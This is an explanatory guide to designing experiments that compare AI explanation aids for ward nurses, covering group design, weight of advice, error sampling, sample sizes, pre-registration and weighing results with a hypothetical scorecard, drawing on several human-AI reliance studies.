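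The hospital then gives each kind of error a weight based on how serious it is. It should set these weights before it sees any results, because afterwards it could easily choose weights that favour a particular aid.

It also helps to ask the nurse for her estimate of the risk as well as her decision. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), a study of laypeople predicting rearrest, stresses the importance of asking for probabilities separately from decisions. Suppose two nurses both put a patient's risk at 15%, but one calls and the other waits. They agree about the risk but disagree about whether it is high enough to call. An aid that changes nurses' risk estimates is giving them information about patients, whereas one that changes only the level of risk at which they call is making them more or less cautious.

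### Choose the groups

A comparison of two aids needs at least four groups: no AI, advice alone, advice with the first aid, and advice with the second. The first two groups let the hospital separate the value of the advice from what Guo and colleagues call the behavioural value of the explanation.

A fifth group could see an empty explanation. Researchers can also deliberately test faulty explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had people guess ages from photographs with an AI's help, in a trial designed to vary explanation quality separately from model quality. If nurses do equally well with good and faulty explanations from the same tool, they are probably not using the explanations' content.

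The groups being compared should be about the same size. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), by Zana Buçinca's team, had 18 people with no AI, 19 with unexplained advice and 65 with explanations. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those with advice alone (p = .02). Dividing the 84 people in these two groups evenly would have reduced the margin of error on that difference by roughly a sixth.

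Everything else should be the same in each group, including the cases, the AI's outputs and any feedback. Feedback can matter more than the aid. In two experiments, Ahn and colleagues asked participants to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Telling participants what happened increased their reliance on the AI more, and more consistently, than explaining its predictions did.

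A hospital with few nurses could have each nurse use every aid, with different cases for each aid and an order that varies between nurses. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the aid from differences between nurses. But nurses may carry lessons from one aid to the next. If one aid teaches a nurse that alerts driven by the pulse are often false, she will still know this when she uses the next.

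### Ask for a first judgement, or show the advice at once?

Wang and Yin asked for a prediction before they showed the AI's, which the ratios for relative reliance require.

With probability estimates, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the advice. Ahn and colleagues used a standard measure:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate).

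If a nurse first puts the risk at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is (20 − 30) / (20 − 60) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate. The weight measures how much she relied on the AI, but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

The drawback is that making a first judgement can itself reduce overreliance, as can other kinds of cognitive forcing. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) notes that AI systems often show the recommendation and explanation as soon as the person faces the decision. When comparing aids, the hospital should usually present its tool as it will appear on the ward.

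The hospital can leave out the first judgement and still measure the effect of the advice, because the group with no AI shows how often nurses would have been right about the same cases. If unaided nurses spot 70% of the deteriorating patients whom the tool calls stable, and nurses with the tool spot 40%, the advice has clearly done harm on those cases. The hospital can't tell which nurses changed their minds, but it doesn't need to know that to choose an aid.

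### Include enough AI errors

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and each nurse sees 20 cases. She meets only

20 × 0.10 = 2 AI errors.

Her score for catching errors can therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the hospital picks the cases at random for each nurse, about 12% of nurses will get no cases with errors (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

Recruiting more nurses only partly solves the problem. If 50 nurses see the same 20 cases and the AI is wrong in two of them, the hospital gets 100 responses to only two different errors. If one of those errors happens to be obvious from the patient's blood pressure, the results will depend largely on that case and provide little evidence about the aid.

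A rule of thumb gives the number of responses that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates:

responses = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference. To tell an aid with which nurses catch 40% of errors from one with which they catch 50%, the hospital needs 16 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.01 = 396 responses per group. That means 198 nurses per group if each meets two errors, or 50 if each meets eight. Both numbers are too low in practice, because the formula treats every response as independent, and a nurse who misses one error is more likely to miss the next.

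The obvious solution is to choose more cases where the AI is wrong, such as eight out of 20. But this can reverse the ranking of the aids if the hospital looks only at overall accuracy. Here are two invented aids:

| | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Overall in the test, 60% right | Overall on the ward, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid X | 95% | 40% | 73.0% | 89.5% |
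| Aid Y | 88% | 60% | 76.8% | 85.2% |

Aid Y scores higher in the test, but aid X would lead to more correct decisions on the ward. The hospital should therefore report the first two columns separately, then combine them in the proportions it expects in real use.

This calculation can't correct for the extra suspicion that frequent errors cause. The alternative is to give each nurse 80 cases over four sessions, with the AI wrong in eight of them. It is then right as often as it is on the ward, but the test takes four times as long.

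In some experiments, the AI makes no errors. The assistant in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* always gave correct recommendations, which suited a study of whether people learn from an AI. In a comparison of explanation aids with the same design, participants could score perfectly by accepting every recommendation without checking it.

### Recruit the people who will use the aid

The participants should be nurses from wards like the one that will use the tool, since knowledge of the subject seems to change which aids work. These nurses are hard to recruit. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a similar difficulty in testing explanations with fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their normal work to take part.

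Researchers can reduce the cost by simplifying the test. Liao and colleagues describe Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's scheme, which ranks evaluations from most to least realistic: real users doing the real task, people doing a simplified task, and calculations that involve no people. Liao and colleagues argue that a simplified task should still test what matters in real use. For decision support, they suggest asking people whether a particular prediction is uncertain, because asking them to predict the AI's output doesn't test whether they can judge uncertainty.

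Screening ten aids on online volunteers and trying only the best two on nurses could rule out an aid that would help nurses. Judging by Wang and Yin's results, a screening on the forest task might have ruled out feature contributions. Volunteers are more useful for finding problems that don't depend on medical knowledge, such as a label too small to read or a colour that people misinterpret.

### Name the main outcome in advance

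If a hospital compares four aids with advice alone on five standards, it makes 20 comparisons. If none of the aids has any effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The hospital should therefore choose one main outcome, such as the total harm from wrong decisions, and publish that choice before it collects data. It can still report the other results, but it should treat them as hypotheses to test later.

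Ahn and colleagues' two experiments illustrate why this matters. Charts of the factors that mattered overall significantly increased reliance on the AI in the first experiment, with 800 people, but not in the second, with 711. A team that ran only the first could have published a positive result in good faith.

The researchers had registered a plan to leave out cases where a person's first estimate was within five percentage points of the AI's, but they later raised this limit to 15. They also changed their planned measure of accuracy. They disclosed both changes and repeated the analysis with other limits, and they report that the effect of explanations on reliance was not robust to the choice of limit. Without a registered plan, readers could not have known that the limit had changed.

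### 16.2% against 37.5%

A comparison can easily seem more decisive than it is, as a recent experiment shows. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 people on ten visual puzzles each. For each puzzle, they chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. One group had no AI. The other groups saw an AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave each option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles.

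People given written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, and people given probabilities recovered from 37.5%. That looks like a strong argument against written explanations, and the first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, made this case. Its abstract claimed that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

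The researchers posted a revision on 18 August 2026 with a new title and a more cautious conclusion, that no single kind of support is best everywhere. The revision gives the same two percentages but reports that the differences in recovery across the four groups with AI were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the four kinds of support were equally good, differences at least this large would appear in about one in 18 experiments.

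This result is close to the usual significance threshold, so it would be wrong to conclude that the aids are equally good. It would also be wrong to treat the gap between the highest and lowest of the four groups as if the researchers had planned to test only those two.

The percentages also come from small samples. Each group had 20 people, and each person met four errors, so 16.2% is 13 recoveries out of 80 and 37.5% is 30 out of 80. The researchers did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed.

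The groups also saw answers from different AI systems. The written explanations came with answers from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came with answers from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles separately for each group so that each AI would be right on six of ten. One group's AI errors may have been easier to spot regardless of the aid.

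"Recovery" is also a strict measure because it required people to reject the AI's answer and then find the right one among the remaining seven. Some participants probably realised that the AI was wrong but still failed to solve the puzzle, since people without AI solved only 24.6% of them. A nurse who can only wait or call doesn't have this problem, because rejecting a wrong "wait" leaves her with the right answer.

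A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems by showing the advice and the explanation in stages. The 27 participants answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing its explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

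People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. This design can't show how people would have behaved if they had seen everything at once, but each person serves as their own comparison.

Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other people questions from the American law school admission test, and the ranking reversed. People with written explanations recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors and were right 72.5% of the time overall. Those with probabilities recovered from 35.0% and were right 47.0% of the time. A likely reason the probabilities helped less, given in the paper's first version, is that the AI usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right. A reader can also check a written argument about a text against the text itself.

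The advantage in overall accuracy is large and clear. The result for recovery is harder to assess because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake. People who saw the AI's answers without explanations were right 48.5% of the time, but the experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether those answers helped.

### A hypothetical scorecard

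Even after a perfect experiment, the hospital has to combine several results for each aid. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A hospital tests two explanation aids for a tool that predicts whether patients will deteriorate. One is a paragraph written by a language model. The other shows how often the tool has been right about similar patients. The results below are for 100 patients whom the tool labels "stable". Of these, 90 are stable and 10 will deteriorate. An unneeded call carries a penalty of 1 and a missed deterioration a penalty of 4.

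| | No AI | Advice only | Written explanation | Record on similar patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients caught, out of 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Unneeded calls, out of 90 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 75 | 87 | 89 | 85 |
| Total cost of errors | 34 | 31 | 32 | 27 |

With the written explanation, people get the most decisions right, but they miss seven of the AI's ten errors, and the total cost is slightly higher than with advice alone.

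The hospital also measures understanding, satisfaction and uncertainty awareness, and puts everything on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Written explanation | Record on similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's outputs predicted correctly | 80 | 70 |
| Satisfaction, as a share of the maximum | 90 | 60 |
| Telling the tool's right outputs from wrong ones (AUC × 100) | 58 | 70 |
| Right advice followed | 96 | 88 |
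| AI errors caught | 30 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 89 | 85 |
| Average | 73.8 | 72.2 |

The hospital could choose using a weighted sum, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. With equal weights, the written explanation has the highest total, mainly because nurses like it much more.

AIhub describes this combination of results in an experiment on matching conference papers with reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text thought the highlights were helpful. The highlights made them more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse.

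The other way is to set a minimum first. The hospital might require nurses to catch at least as many AI errors with an aid as with the advice alone, which is four out of ten. Nurses catch only three with the written explanation but six with the record on similar patients, so the hospital chooses the record. If several aids had met the minimum, the hospital would compare them on the other measures.

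The weighted sum has several advantages. It uses all the information, and the hospital has to state how much each standard matters. It also avoids a sharp cutoff. With a minimum of 50%, a hospital would reject an aid that scored 49% and accept one that scored 51%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Liao and colleagues also found that different uses of AI call for different priorities, which a hospital can express through the weights.

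The weights are hard to justify and can decide the result. If the hospital gives "AI errors caught" twice the weight of the other measures, the record on similar patients scores higher, 70.4 to 67.6. The two aids tie when that weight is a third higher than the others. Few committees could explain why the weight should be 1.2 rather than 1.5, yet that choice changes which aid scores higher. The sum also counts some things twice, since correct decisions already depend on how often nurses follow right advice and catch errors.

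A more serious objection is that a weighted sum lets an aid make up for uncaught errors by being pleasant to read. The hospital keeps a nurse in charge of the decision largely so that she can catch the tool's mistakes. If an aid makes her worse at this, her liking it does not help the patients she misses. This is the best argument for a minimum, and it seems right in safety-critical work.

A minimum for catching errors is not enough by itself. A nurse who ignored the tool and called the team for every patient would catch all ten deteriorating patients and pass. She would also make 90 unneeded calls, for a total penalty of 90. The hospital therefore needs to limit unneeded calls as well, or choose the aid with the lowest total penalty among those that pass.

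The total harm is also a weighted sum, but its weights describe harm to patients and staff, so clinicians can debate them sensibly. In this example, the record on similar patients leads to less total harm than the written explanation if a missed deterioration is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an unneeded call. If the hospital is sure that it is, the total harm and the minimum lead to the same choice. If the hospital is unsure, the minimum protects patients in case the weights are wrong.

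The hospital still has to decide where to set the minimum. Nurses' performance with advice alone would be a lenient standard, because seeing the word "stable" already reassures them about patients they would otherwise worry about. Without AI, nurses catch seven of the ten. If the hospital required seven, both aids would fail, and it would have to consider showing nurses the tool's alerts but never the word "stable".
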